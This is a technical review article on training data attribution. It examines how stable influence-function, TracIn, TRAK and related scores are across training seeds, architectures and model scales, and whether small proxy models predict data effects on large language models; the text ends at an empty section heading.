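# Instability of influence scores across training seeds, architectures and scales

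## What influence scores measure and how their stability is tested

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to examples in its training data. An influence score estimates how much one training example changed the model's output, or its error, on a given input, called the query. Engineers use influence scores to find mislabelled examples, choose training data and trace a fact the model states to its source documents. Some have also proposed using the scores to pay the owners of the data. The mathematics comes from robust statistics, which in the 1970s studied how far a single observation can move an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

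A training example's influence score for a given query often differs between two models trained on the same data. The models may differ only in their training seed, which determines the random initial weights and data order, or also in design and size. Researchers disagree about what this instability implies. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) found scores highly sensitive to the seed and argued that influence is always relative to the state of a particular model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) found that changes in training data generally affect small and large language models similarly. Other researchers think influence must first be defined, either as an average over many training runs or as the effect in a single run.

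### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error averaged over the training examples. The direct way to measure what one example contributed is to train with and without it, then compare the two models on the query. The difference is called the leave-one-out effect. In the definition K and Søgaard use, both runs have the same settings and random initialisation, so only the example changes. Scoring all n examples this way takes n more training runs, which is impractical for a large model.

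The influence function estimates the same difference without retraining. Suppose that training has found the weights that minimise the average loss. Count one example z slightly more heavily in that average and the minimum moves slightly; calculus gives the direction and the rate of the movement. Removing z amounts to lowering its share of the average by 1/n, so the estimate is the rate multiplied by −1/n. For the loss on a query q, the predicted change on removing z is

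(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor, the training gradient, measures how the loss on z responds to a small increase in each weight. The first gradient measures the same for the loss on the query. The factor between them is the inverse of H, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move. In directions where the average loss is nearly flat, the weights can move with little effect on it, so the inverse Hessian makes the estimated movement large. A positive result means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z was helping.

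The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Neural networks break both assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that a network with more weights than its data can determine has many optima, and that training usually stops at weights that are not optimal. The Hessian may then be singular, meaning that the loss has no curvature in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes the original form of the influence function as performing poorly in practice.

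The usual repair is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every entry on the diagonal of H and inverts H + λI instead, where I is the identity matrix. If λ is large enough, every direction curves upwards and the inverse exists. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping amounts to a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the trained ones. A damped influence function therefore estimates how the weights would respond to a removal if they had to stay close to their trained values. Bae and colleagues developed this into an alternative target, the proximal Bregman response function, which also penalises changes in the network's predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this target for language models.

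The choice of λ is itself a source of instability. Damping shrinks the contribution of flat directions far more than that of steep ones, so it can reorder examples as well as scale their scores. K and Søgaard found that small changes in λ changed scores a lot. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that there is no clear ground truth for tuning λ.

### One minimum and many

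Take the three numbers 1, 2 and 6, and fit a single value θ to them by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)². The fitted value is the mean, 3. The training gradient of the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The influence function predicts that removing 6 will shift θ by one third of −3, which is −1. The mean of the remaining two numbers is 1.5, so the exact shift is −1.5. The other two removals come out the same way:

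| Example removed | Predicted shift of θ | Exact shift of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +1.0 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

Every prediction is a third too small because the formula uses the curvature of all three examples when only two remain. For a mean of n numbers, the error is 1/n of the true change, which is negligible for a large dataset. A similar method, the one-step Newton update, recomputes the curvature without the removed example and gives the exact answer here.

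The seed changes the starting value of θ and the order of the numbers, but the loss has only one minimum, so training that runs to convergence ends at θ = 3. The scores depend only on the data and that minimum, so they are also the same for every seed.

Now suppose the model has two weights, a and b, and predicts their sum for every training example. Any pair that adds up to 3 fits the data equally well, so the minima form a line. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights downhill step by step. For a loss of this kind, it ends at the minimum nearest its starting point. A run that starts at a = 0, b = 0 ends at a = 1.5, b = 1.5, while a run that starts at a = 2, b = 0 ends at a = 2.5, b = 0.5. If the model's answer to some query equals a, and the correct answer is 2, the first run's answer is 0.5 too low and the second's is 0.5 too high.

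Removing the example 6 and retraining each model from its old starting point lowers a to 0.75 in the first run and increases the error on the query to 1.25. In the second run, a drops to 1.75 and the error shrinks to 0.25. The example 6 therefore helped the first model and harmed the second. These are exact leave-one-out effects, and they have opposite signs because the two runs started in different places.

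Real networks have millions or billions of weights and, as Bae and colleagues note, many optima. Which one a run reaches depends heavily on the details of its optimisation, so retraining from the already trained weights can end somewhere other than retraining from fresh random ones. Bae and colleagues called this difference the warm-start gap and counted it among five sources of mismatch between influence functions and actual retraining. The warm-start gap, the damping penalty and the fact that training stops early dominated. The other two sources, the linear approximation and the error in computing the inverse, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Most of the mismatch they measured therefore arises because influence functions estimate a different quantity from the one retraining measures, and better numerical methods would not remove it.

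### Other ways to compute a score

The gradient dot product multiplies the query gradient and the training gradient entry by entry and sums the results, without using the Hessian. The score is high when a training step on the example would also lower the loss on the query. A variant, the gradient cosine, divides by the lengths of both gradients, which stops examples with unusually large gradients from dominating.

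TracIn measures influence over the course of training. In its ideal form, the model trains on one example at a time, and TracIn attributes each step's change in the query loss to the example used in that step. The practical version takes gradient dot products at several saved checkpoints, weights each by the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and sums them.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. It compresses every example's gradient with a random matrix and scores the compressed gradients with a formula close to the influence function. It then averages over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

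Datamodels estimate influence by experiment instead of calculus. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on the query, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. Each example's score is its coefficient in the regression. Park and colleagues regard datamodels as a kind of oracle for attribution, but accurate ones may take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

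The methods that need less compute recover leave-one-out effects better for some kinds of model than for others. For a benchmark in *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) retrained two models 5,000 times each on a set of 5,000 images of handwritten digits, leaving out a different image each time. On logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, all the methods did better than chance and most influence-function variants did very well. On a small three-layer network trained on the same images, none of the methods worked well.

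### What can differ between two sets of scores

A stability study compares two sets of scores for the same query and training examples. The sets can differ in four ways, and a low correlation means something different in each case.

One way to test stability is to vary the training seed. K and Søgaard tested the seed's parts separately, using a small image classifier and 1,000 pictures of the digits 0 and 1. They changed only the initial weights, then only the data order, and in a further test the batch size, which is the number of examples in each training step. Each test compared four variants in six pairs and averaged the agreement over 200 test images. A seed does not always control all the randomness in a run. The survey by Deng and colleagues also lists limited floating-point precision, which can make two nominally identical runs diverge.

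Architecture, the type and arrangement of a network's layers, is separate from scale, though studies often change both at once. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* by using two image networks of about 11 million weights each. One was a deeper version of the model they wanted to explain, and the other had a different layout. Scale can mean the number of weights or the amount of computation. Because Khaddaj and colleagues trained larger language models on proportionally more text, their largest model had 19 times as many weights as their smallest but used 370 times as much computation.

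Changing the architecture or scale always changes the seed too, since a small network cannot start from a large network's initial weights. The correlation between a small and a large model's influence scores is therefore hard to interpret without the scores' reliability, which is the correlation between two models of the same kind that differ only in seed. If two small models trained from different seeds agree no better with each other than with the large model, the disagreement may have nothing to do with size.

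The last source of variation is the computation of the scores, which can involve random choices such as TRAK's random matrix. Koh and Liang's fast method for the inverse Hessian also draws training examples at random and averages several repeats. On a digit classifier, ten repeats of 5,000 draws gave accurate scores, while a single repeat gave noisier scores that still identified the most influential examples. These random choices are the estimation seed. Recomputing the scores on the same trained model measures its effect, and using more computation reduces it. Changing the training seed can change how the data affected the model, so two runs can differ even when every score is exact. TRAK draws a new matrix for every model, so differences between its scores on two differently seeded models combine the effects of the training seed and the estimation seed.

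### Correlation and overlap

Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between two sets of scores fits a straight line. A value of 1 means a perfect fit with an upward slope, and 0 means no linear relationship. It ignores differences of scale, so the predicted and exact shifts for the numbers 1, 2 and 6 correlate perfectly even though each prediction is a third too small. A few very large scores can also determine the correlation across thousands of examples.

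Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so extreme values have less effect on the result. But it weights every example equally, including the many whose influence is close to zero and whose order is mostly noise. According to earlier work that Park and colleagues rely on, scores on neural networks are often sparse, meaning that each query depends on only a few training examples. Two models could agree on those few and still show a low Spearman correlation.

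Overlap is the share of top-ranked examples that appear in both rankings. It is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated rankings that each select the top k of n examples share k/n of their selections on average, which is 10 per cent for the top tenth but 0.01 per cent for the top 100 of a million documents. An overlap of 15 per cent would be only 1.5 times the chance level in the first case, but 1,500 times in the second. Overlap also depends on the choice of k, and it leaves out the examples at the bottom of the ranking, which may be strongly harmful.

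The choice of measure can change how stable a method appears. K and Søgaard repeated their test with pictures of the letters A and B. Across different initial weights, influence functions had a Pearson correlation of 0.00 and the gradient cosine had one of 0.96, which makes the first method look useless and the second nearly perfect. The overlap of the top tenth was much closer, at 27 per cent for influence functions and 35 per cent for the gradient cosine, both above chance but far from agreement.

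None of these measures tests whether the scores are correct. A method that ignored the model and ranked examples by a fixed property of the text would produce the same ranking for every seed. In K and Søgaard's experiments, the methods least sensitive to the seed were also the worst at finding examples planted to corrupt a model.

### The linear datamodeling score

To test accuracy one has to retrain. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced, does so with large random changes to the data instead of single removals. One draws m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, all containing the same fraction of it, trains a model on each, and records its output f on the query q. The scores supply a prediction for each subset, namely the sum of the scores τᵢ of the examples in it. With ρ for the Spearman correlation,

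LDS = ρ( {f(q; S₁), …, f(q; Sₘ)}, {Σ τᵢ over S₁, …, Σ τᵢ over Sₘ} )

Researchers usually average the result over many queries. A value of 1 means the scores rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a value of 0 means they give no information about that order.

The LDS can be calculated by hand when the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6 and the model's output is their mean. Each number's score is the predicted effect of including it, which is the predicted shift from removing it with the sign reversed. The scores are −0.67 for 1, −0.33 for 2 and +1 for 6. They sum to −1 for the subset {1, 2}, +0.33 for {1, 6} and +0.67 for {2, 6}, and the means after retraining on those subsets are 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The summed scores and the retrained means rank the subsets in the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though every score is a third too small in magnitude.

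In their experiments, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half of the data, trained five models on every subset with different seeds, and averaged the five outputs before computing the correlation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) takes the same approach, and *Daunce* (2025) states explicitly that the target is the expected output over the randomness of training. An LDS of this kind tests expected influence, the average effect of an example over many runs. It can give a low score to a method that correctly describes single-run influence, the effect on one particular run. Zhang and colleagues call this a limitation because several methods, including TracIn, are designed to explain a single run.

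LDS also has a version for pairs of models. The scores come from a proxy model, on which an analyst can compute them, and the retrained outputs come from the target model, which the analyst wants to explain. Zhang and colleagues retrained each target on 50 random subsets and correlated the retrained model's outputs with sums of the proxy's scores. A high value means that the proxy's scores predict how the target would respond to a change in its training data.

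LDS adds scores up, so it cannot represent examples that substitute for each other. K and Søgaard give the example of two neighbouring data points where removing either one hardly moves a classifier's boundary, but removing both moves it completely. Khaddaj and colleagues observe that the randomness of retraining also adds error that no scoring method can eliminate. LDS values are low in practice. When Zhang and colleagues used a proxy identical in design to the target, TRAK reached 0.32 for a small image network and 0.17 for the language model GPT-2. A proxy's LDS can be interpreted only by comparing it with figures like these.

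Two models can have the same LDS, and so predict the effects of data equally well, while their scores for individual documents barely agree. If each model predicts a subset's effect by summing its documents' scores, the correlation between the two models' predictions over random subsets of a fixed size equals the Pearson correlation between their scores. Suppose each model's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the retrained outputs, and the two models' errors are independent. The correlation between their scores is then only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

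### Scores for models that outsiders cannot open

Every method described here needs more than a model's outputs. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK require gradients, and therefore the weights, while datamodels and LDS require the ability to retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues note that developers of commercial language models such as GPT-4 typically disclose neither weights nor architecture and offer access only through an interface that returns outputs. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues assume that an outsider at least has the full training dataset, because attribution methods score the examples in it. Outsiders usually don't have the dataset for a closed model either.

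A writer who wants to know whether her books shaped a closed commercial model can therefore compute influence scores only on an open one. The two models will differ in seed, and very likely in architecture, scale and training data. She then needs to know how much of what the open model's scores show would also hold for the closed one.

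## The case that influence scores hold only for the run that produced them

On the most pessimistic view, an influence score applies only to the training run that produced it. If scores disagree widely between two networks that differ only in seed, an open model's scores are unlikely to apply to a closed model that also differs in size, design and data. The evidence comes mainly from experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which researchers trained small classifiers many times.

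### Retraining one small classifier

K and Søgaard retrained a simple convolutional network, a common design for recognising images. It had to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and As from Bs in a second set of about 800 training images. Both tasks were easy, and the networks classified 95 to 100 per cent of the images correctly. Besides influence functions, TracIn and the two gradient products, K and Søgaard tested representer point selection, which splits a prediction into contributions from the training examples. An example scores highly if it resembles the query in the network's last hidden layer and its loss is still sensitive to the network's output.

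The table shows how well the scores for the digits agreed after each change to training. The first three columns of numbers are average Pearson correlations.

| Method | New initial weights | New data order | New batch size | Overlap of top tenth, new initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.147 | 19% |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 26% |
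| TracIn, ideal form | 0.574 | 0.354 | – | 55% |
| TracIn, practical form | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 56% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.901 | 59% |
| Representer point selection | 0.862 | 0.972 | 0.936 | 62% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 55% |

Images' influence function scores on one network had a correlation of only 0.023 with their scores on the next, so one score gave practically no information about the other. The network was small enough for K and Søgaard to invert the Hessian exactly, so random error in the inverse cannot explain the low correlation, though they still had to choose a damping value.

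The leave-one-out figure matters more because researchers usually treat retraining without an example as the ground truth for judging methods that take less compute, and here that ground truth changed with the seed. A method that perfectly reproduced one network's leave-one-out effects would have had a correlation of about 0.04 with the effects in the next network. On the letters, the correlation was 0.008, and the top tenths of two rankings shared 11.6 per cent of their images, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

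The remaining methods look far steadier, but even their top tenths overlapped by only 55 to 62 per cent after a change of initial weights. Scores from the ideal form of TracIn changed most with a new data order, as one would expect, because that form uses every training step, while the practical form uses only one checkpoint after each pass through the data.

The near-zero figures could mean that an image had different effects in different runs, or that its effect was too small to measure in any of them. When a network already classifies nearly every image correctly, removing one image in 1,000 barely changes its loss on a query, and random variation in training can be larger than that change. K and Søgaard favoured the first explanation and based their argument on how networks learn.

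### Near-duplicates and the state of the model

Part of the argument rests on an example in which two neighbouring points together hold a classifier's boundary in place. Removing either point leaves the other to hold the boundary, so both leave-one-out effects are close to zero. A reader of the two scores would conclude that neither point matters, although the pair determines the classifier's behaviour in that region.

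The seed can change influence scores by changing the order of the training examples. Suppose a model has one weight θ, which starts at 0, and two identical training examples with the value 4. The loss on each is ½(θ − 4)², the query is the same as the examples, and each training step moves θ halfway to 4. The step on the first example moves θ from 0 to 2 and lowers the query loss from 8 to 2. The step on the second moves θ to 3 and lowers the loss from 2 to 0.5. The ideal form of TracIn therefore gives 6 to the first example and 1.5 to the second. Reversing the order swaps the scores, even though the final model is the same.

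Leave-one-out retraining gives the twins equal scores but understates their combined effect. When only one is removed, training ends at θ = 2 with a query loss of 2, so each has an effect of 1.5. Removing both raises the loss by 7.5, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. Both methods are numerically correct, but the two examples share a contribution, and the data do not determine how to divide it.

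Shuffling does move credit this way in real networks. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) saw the score of one digit image drop sharply when it swapped places with another image of the same class. Redundancy also affects language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applied influence functions to a model with 67 million parameters, and lists as a limitation that the scores may miss a group of sentences when only removing the whole group has a measurable effect. A writer's book has many partial substitutes in a large text collection, such as excerpts, reviews and summaries. One run could learn a fact from the book and another could learn it from a review, with the same result.

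The calculation also illustrates K and Søgaard's other argument, which concerns the state of the model. The same example was worth 6 when θ was 0 and 1.5 when θ was 2. A training step changes the loss by an amount that depends on both the example and the weights at that moment, yet TracIn gives the example all the credit. K and Søgaard therefore define influence conditionally. If Wₜ is the state of the weights before a step on example z and Wₜ₊₁ the state after it, then

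I(z, q | Wₜ) = L(q; Wₜ) − L(q; Wₜ₊₁)

is the influence of z on the query q, given the state Wₜ. Runs with different seeds pass through different states, so they give the same example different influence.

Leave-one-out retraining has the same problem. If a run first uses z at step k, removing z changes every state after step k, and with it the contribution of every later example. The difference in the final loss therefore includes both z's direct effect and these later changes. K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out effects can serve as a gold standard only for convex problems, where training has a single solution.

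These arguments show that influence can vary from run to run, but not by how much. K and Søgaard proposed averaging each score over many networks to get scores that hold more widely, and tested this by comparing the averages from two separate sets of 20. On the digits, the correlation rose from 0.81 between single networks to 0.94 between averages for the practical form of TracIn, and from 0.76 to 0.96 for the gradient dot product. The correlation for leave-one-out effects rose from 0.24 to 0.60 on the digits but stayed near zero on the letters, and for influence functions it stayed near zero on both. So for the two least stable methods, 20 networks were too few to reveal a common ranking on the letters, if one existed.

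### Stable scores can be wrong

K and Søgaard tested whether it would help to choose the method whose scores correlate most highly between seeds. They did this by planting training examples whose influence they knew. They stamped a small mark on 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that a network trained on them learns to associate the mark with the label 1. When such a network classifies a marked test image of a 0 as a 1, the marked training images should receive the highest scores. They did the same with the letters, and averaged each method's scores over 20 networks.

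Of the stable methods, K and Søgaard describe representer point selection and the two gradient products as the worst at this task, but their detailed results are more mixed. On the digits, every method picked out the marked images. On the letters, both forms of TracIn succeeded, while representer point selection, the gradient dot product and influence functions failed. Influence functions were also among the least stable methods. K and Søgaard contradict themselves on the gradient cosine, the most stable method by Pearson correlation. They list it among the failures on the letters in their introduction, but among the successes in their description of the results. The experiment is weak evidence that more stable methods are less accurate, but it does show that a method can give nearly the same scores for every seed and still miss the examples that caused the behaviour.

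### How large is the effect compared with the noise?

A correlation between the scores from two runs does not show whether an individual example has a dependable effect. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) addresses this by treating both the trained model and the influence score as random variables. Training on a fixed dataset can produce many models, so the leave-one-out effect of an example has a distribution, with a mean and a variance.

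To sample that distribution, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network ten times with a given image and ten times without it. They kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without. They then used a t-test to check whether the average effect differed from zero by more than the noise would explain. The test gives a p-value, the probability of an average at least that large if the true average were zero, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Because they tested every pair of training and test images, they had to keep the datasets tiny, with 150 training images from three classes of digits and 500 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

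With different initial weights, the p-value of the leave-one-out effect averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs, so for most pairs the noise hid any effect. When the initial weights were fixed and only the composition of the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Most of the noise therefore came from the initial weights. With these fixed, almost every training image in the digits had a consistent effect on almost every test image.

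The size of these p-values depends partly on how Nguyen and colleagues defined noise. A well-calibrated test applied to pure noise gives p-values that average 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the test overestimated the noise. One likely reason is that they computed the variance over all pairings of a model trained with the image and a model trained without it, including pairings with different seeds. That variance includes the ordinary difference in loss between seeds, which largely cancels when both models start from the same weights. The analysis therefore tests whether someone who retrains with a new seed would notice the missing image. The effect within a single run may be clearer than the p-values suggest.

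Influence functions were about as noisy as leave-one-out retraining and had averages of 0.352 and 0.575 under new initial weights, compared with 0.003 and 0.356 for the gradient cosine. Nguyen and colleagues call the gradient cosine's steadiness overconfidence and warn against methods that are much steadier than the quantity they estimate. Their warning also applies to K and Søgaard's results, where the correlation across initial weights was 0.955 for the gradient cosine and 0.043 for the leave-one-out effect. On the digits, no method's scores correlated with the leave-one-out effects even after both were averaged over seeds.

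The noise grew as the models became more complex. With fixed initial weights and varying batches, Nguyen and colleagues obtained these average p-values for the leave-one-out effect:

| Model | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional network | 0.025 | 0.623 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer with adapters | 0.786 | 0.777 |

Three models are too few to show whether the trend would continue up to today's language models, where it would make influence scores too noisy to use. The vision transformer also differs from the other two models in architecture as well as size, and Nguyen and colleagues trained only small adapters for it, which are sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The adapters had about 598,000 weights, slightly fewer than the 620,000 in the three-layer network, so the number of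 trained weights cannot explain the increase in noise.

Nguyen and colleagues drew a less pessimistic conclusion. In most of their experiments, a few pairs of training and test images had effects that stood out clearly from the noise, and they recommend trusting influence scores only for such pairs. The variance of influence function scores also tracked the variance of the leave-one-out effects, which may help identify these pairs. Confirming them requires repeated training, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model.

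### Depth, width and weight decay

The claim that a score holds only for the run that produced it assumes that the score is accurate for that run. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested this assumption in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) by comparing influence functions with actual retraining on the same network. To save computation, they usually continued training from the trained weights with one example removed. They did not compare scores across seeds, so their results concern accuracy rather than reliability.

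Basu and colleagues' simplest experiment used the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The network was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. With one hidden layer of five units, influence estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when training used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening the network to eight layers also reduced it considerably. They attributed the effect of depth partly to the sharper curvature of the loss in deep networks, which makes the influence function's straight-line extrapolation less accurate.

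They then tested standard image networks of increasing depth. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss, computed over the 40 training images with the highest influence scores.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
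| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, accuracy falls from the shallow networks to the deep ones on both datasets. The benefit of weight decay is much less regular, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each figure in the table also comes from a single test image, and the choice matters a great deal. For the small convolutional network, which has only 2,600 weights, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Correlations were also much lower for training images with modest scores than for those at the top of the ranking.

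On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted the retraining as well as the scores. When they trained their network for two more passes through the complete data, its overall accuracy rose by 0.03 percentage points, but the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. Such a change from extra training alone can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. They suggested measuring the influence of groups of examples instead.

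### Did the tests create the fragility?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, replied that faulty tests may have made influence functions look worse than they are. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network, with different random initial weights. The curvature of the loss increased with network size, as Basu and colleagues had reported, but depth and width had no significant effect on the correlation between influence scores and retraining results. Epifano and colleagues attributed the earlier report of such an effect to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

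However, they did not repeat the experiment exactly. They retrained only the last layer of each network and computed influence from that layer's weights alone. When the earlier layers of an ordinary classifier stay fixed, the loss is convex in the last layer's weights, and influence functions work best when the loss is convex. The design may therefore have removed much of the difficulty that depth creates.

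Epifano and colleagues also criticised the use of Spearman correlation to measure success. They showed two cases with the same correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimated changes in loss follow the true changes closely apart from their scale, while in the other they deviate widely. Their remaining objection is to retraining from the trained weights. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly after they removed an example, but on MNIST it jumped up and down, a sign that the network had left the minimum around which the influence function makes its estimate.

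When Epifano and colleagues moved to MNIST and CIFAR-10 in their reply, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the larger networks scored as poorly as in the earlier study. They infer that nobody has shown influence functions to be inaccurate on large networks, because the test is unsound there. Their argument defends the method but gives no reason to rely on the scores. K and Søgaard had also observed unstable retraining results when they changed the seed.

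Later researchers have offered explanations for the fragility other than the mismatch of targets that Bae and colleagues identified, but they have not settled the dispute. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) accepts that the scores are fragile and attributes this to the sharpness of the validation loss, which the usual formula does not correct for. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) examines Hessian approximations and describes the numerical solver's error as underexplored.

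### What larger and more recent experiments add

The experiments from 2020 to 2023 all used classifiers of images or flowers. Both K and Søgaard, and Nguyen and colleagues, mainly measured noise across seeds on datasets of at most about 1,000 training examples. Some newer work repeats their findings. Panda and colleagues also found low consistency between seeds for influence functions, TracIn and TRAK on a small digit classifier. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose main result favours agreement between models, note that a new seed can lead to widely different results, so they average over several models. One comparison of language models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters found almost no correlation between their document scores, although the models differed in more than their seeds.

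Other recent experiments suggest that the near-zero leave-one-out correlations partly reflect too few runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small network trained repeatedly on data about concrete, each time with a different example removed. The outputs varied so much between seeds that the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed small but real differences between the removals, which the attribution method predicted. Removing an example can therefore have a common effect across runs even when two single runs appear to have nothing in common.

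*LoRIF* (2026) contains a similar test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each of 50 seeds, the experiment trained one model on 1,024 Wikipedia passages and 50 more models that each lacked one passage, for a total of 2,550 runs. The models for each seed shared their initial weights and batches, apart from the missing passage. After averaging over the seeds, the influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with the leave-one-out effects, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method called LoGRA. Because both the scores and the effects are averages, the experiment doesn't measure how well scores from a single run would do. It does show that some single passages have effects beyond one run, at least for a small dataset.

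Scores can also be steady without such heavy averaging. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) studied a small model trained on 5,000 synthetic tasks to make predictions from tables of data. They ranked whole tasks, instead of single examples, by their influence on the model's average performance on 22 real datasets, then compared the rankings across seeds and other perturbations. The Spearman correlation for influence functions was 0.85 in their main results, though their introduction gives 0.82 for the stability of task rankings. Averaging within tasks and across datasets probably removed much of the noise that K and Søgaard saw with individual images.

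In Bouadi and colleagues' study, the most stable method was also the most accurate. They removed the top tenth of tasks ranked by each method and retrained. Removing the tasks chosen by influence functions did the most damage, followed by TracIn and TRAK in order of their stability. Removing those chosen by a simple similarity measure did less damage than removing tasks at random. Stable scores can still be wrong, as K and Søgaard warn.

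Retraining experiments on language models also provide some evidence that the scores hold beyond the run that produced them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data to test whether high-scoring examples matter. On average they did, although the examples did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact being tested.

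Untrained networks provide the most direct evidence against the strictest form of the pessimistic view. Zhang and colleagues computed scores on networks with random weights and found that TRAK still predicted the effects of retraining better than chance. Averaging over more of these networks improved its predictions. Representer point selection predicted the effects at close to chance level. Part of a TRAK score must therefore depend only on the data and the architecture, and that part can carry over to another run.

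Influence rankings partly agree even across model families. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares rankings from four language models of different families and sizes, and reports substantial but far from complete overlap at the top and bottom. One of the four, Gemma3-4B, showed an unusually large overlap between opposite ends of the rankings.

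## The case that training data influences small and large models alike

Training a large language model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so companies train small proxy models on the candidates, then train the large model on the dataset that works best. This makes sense only if a change in the data affects small and large models in much the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption and concluded that it generally holds, with exceptions for the smallest proxies and for some tests. If they are right, an outsider could learn a good deal about a large closed model by experimenting on a small open one, even though the influence scores of single examples change with the seed.

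### Ten training sets, six tests

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models on ten very different datasets, with one model per dataset at each size from 40 million to 760 million parameters. Five datasets came from single sources: arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia, Semantic Scholar articles, and Markdown files. A sixth was a random sample of a large mixed collection. The other four came from algorithms that pick documents to suit a particular test, and one of these four contained the documents an algorithm had picked as the most harmful.

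They then measured every model's loss on six test sets. C4 and the Pile are general collections of text. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible of several continuations. Each test set gives ten pairs of losses, one for each training set. The table shows how well the small model's losses predict the large model's, measured by R², the share of the variation in the large model's loss that a linear fit to the small model's loss explains. The small model has 57 million parameters, and the large one has 760 million and used 175 times as much computation.

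| Test set | R² across the ten training sets |
|---|---|
| C4 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | 0.97 |
| The Pile | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | 0.65 |

An appendix to the study says the small model in this comparison has 80 million parameters and puts the gap in compute at 85 times, but the gap is large on either account.

With a still smaller proxy, which had about 40 million parameters and used 370 times less computation, agreement weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA but stayed high on the other four tests. Khaddaj and colleagues say in their introduction that proxies this small are generally poor predictors, a harsher judgment than their results support.

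Each loss in the table comes from a single model trained with a single seed, and the small and large models used different seeds. An R² of 0.99 is possible only if the seed affects the loss much less than the choice of dataset does. K and Søgaard's near-zero leave-one-out correlations come from removing a single image, whereas replacing Wikipedia with Markdown files changes every document the model sees. The average loss over a test set is also much less noisy than the loss on one query.

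### Proxies that perform no better than chance

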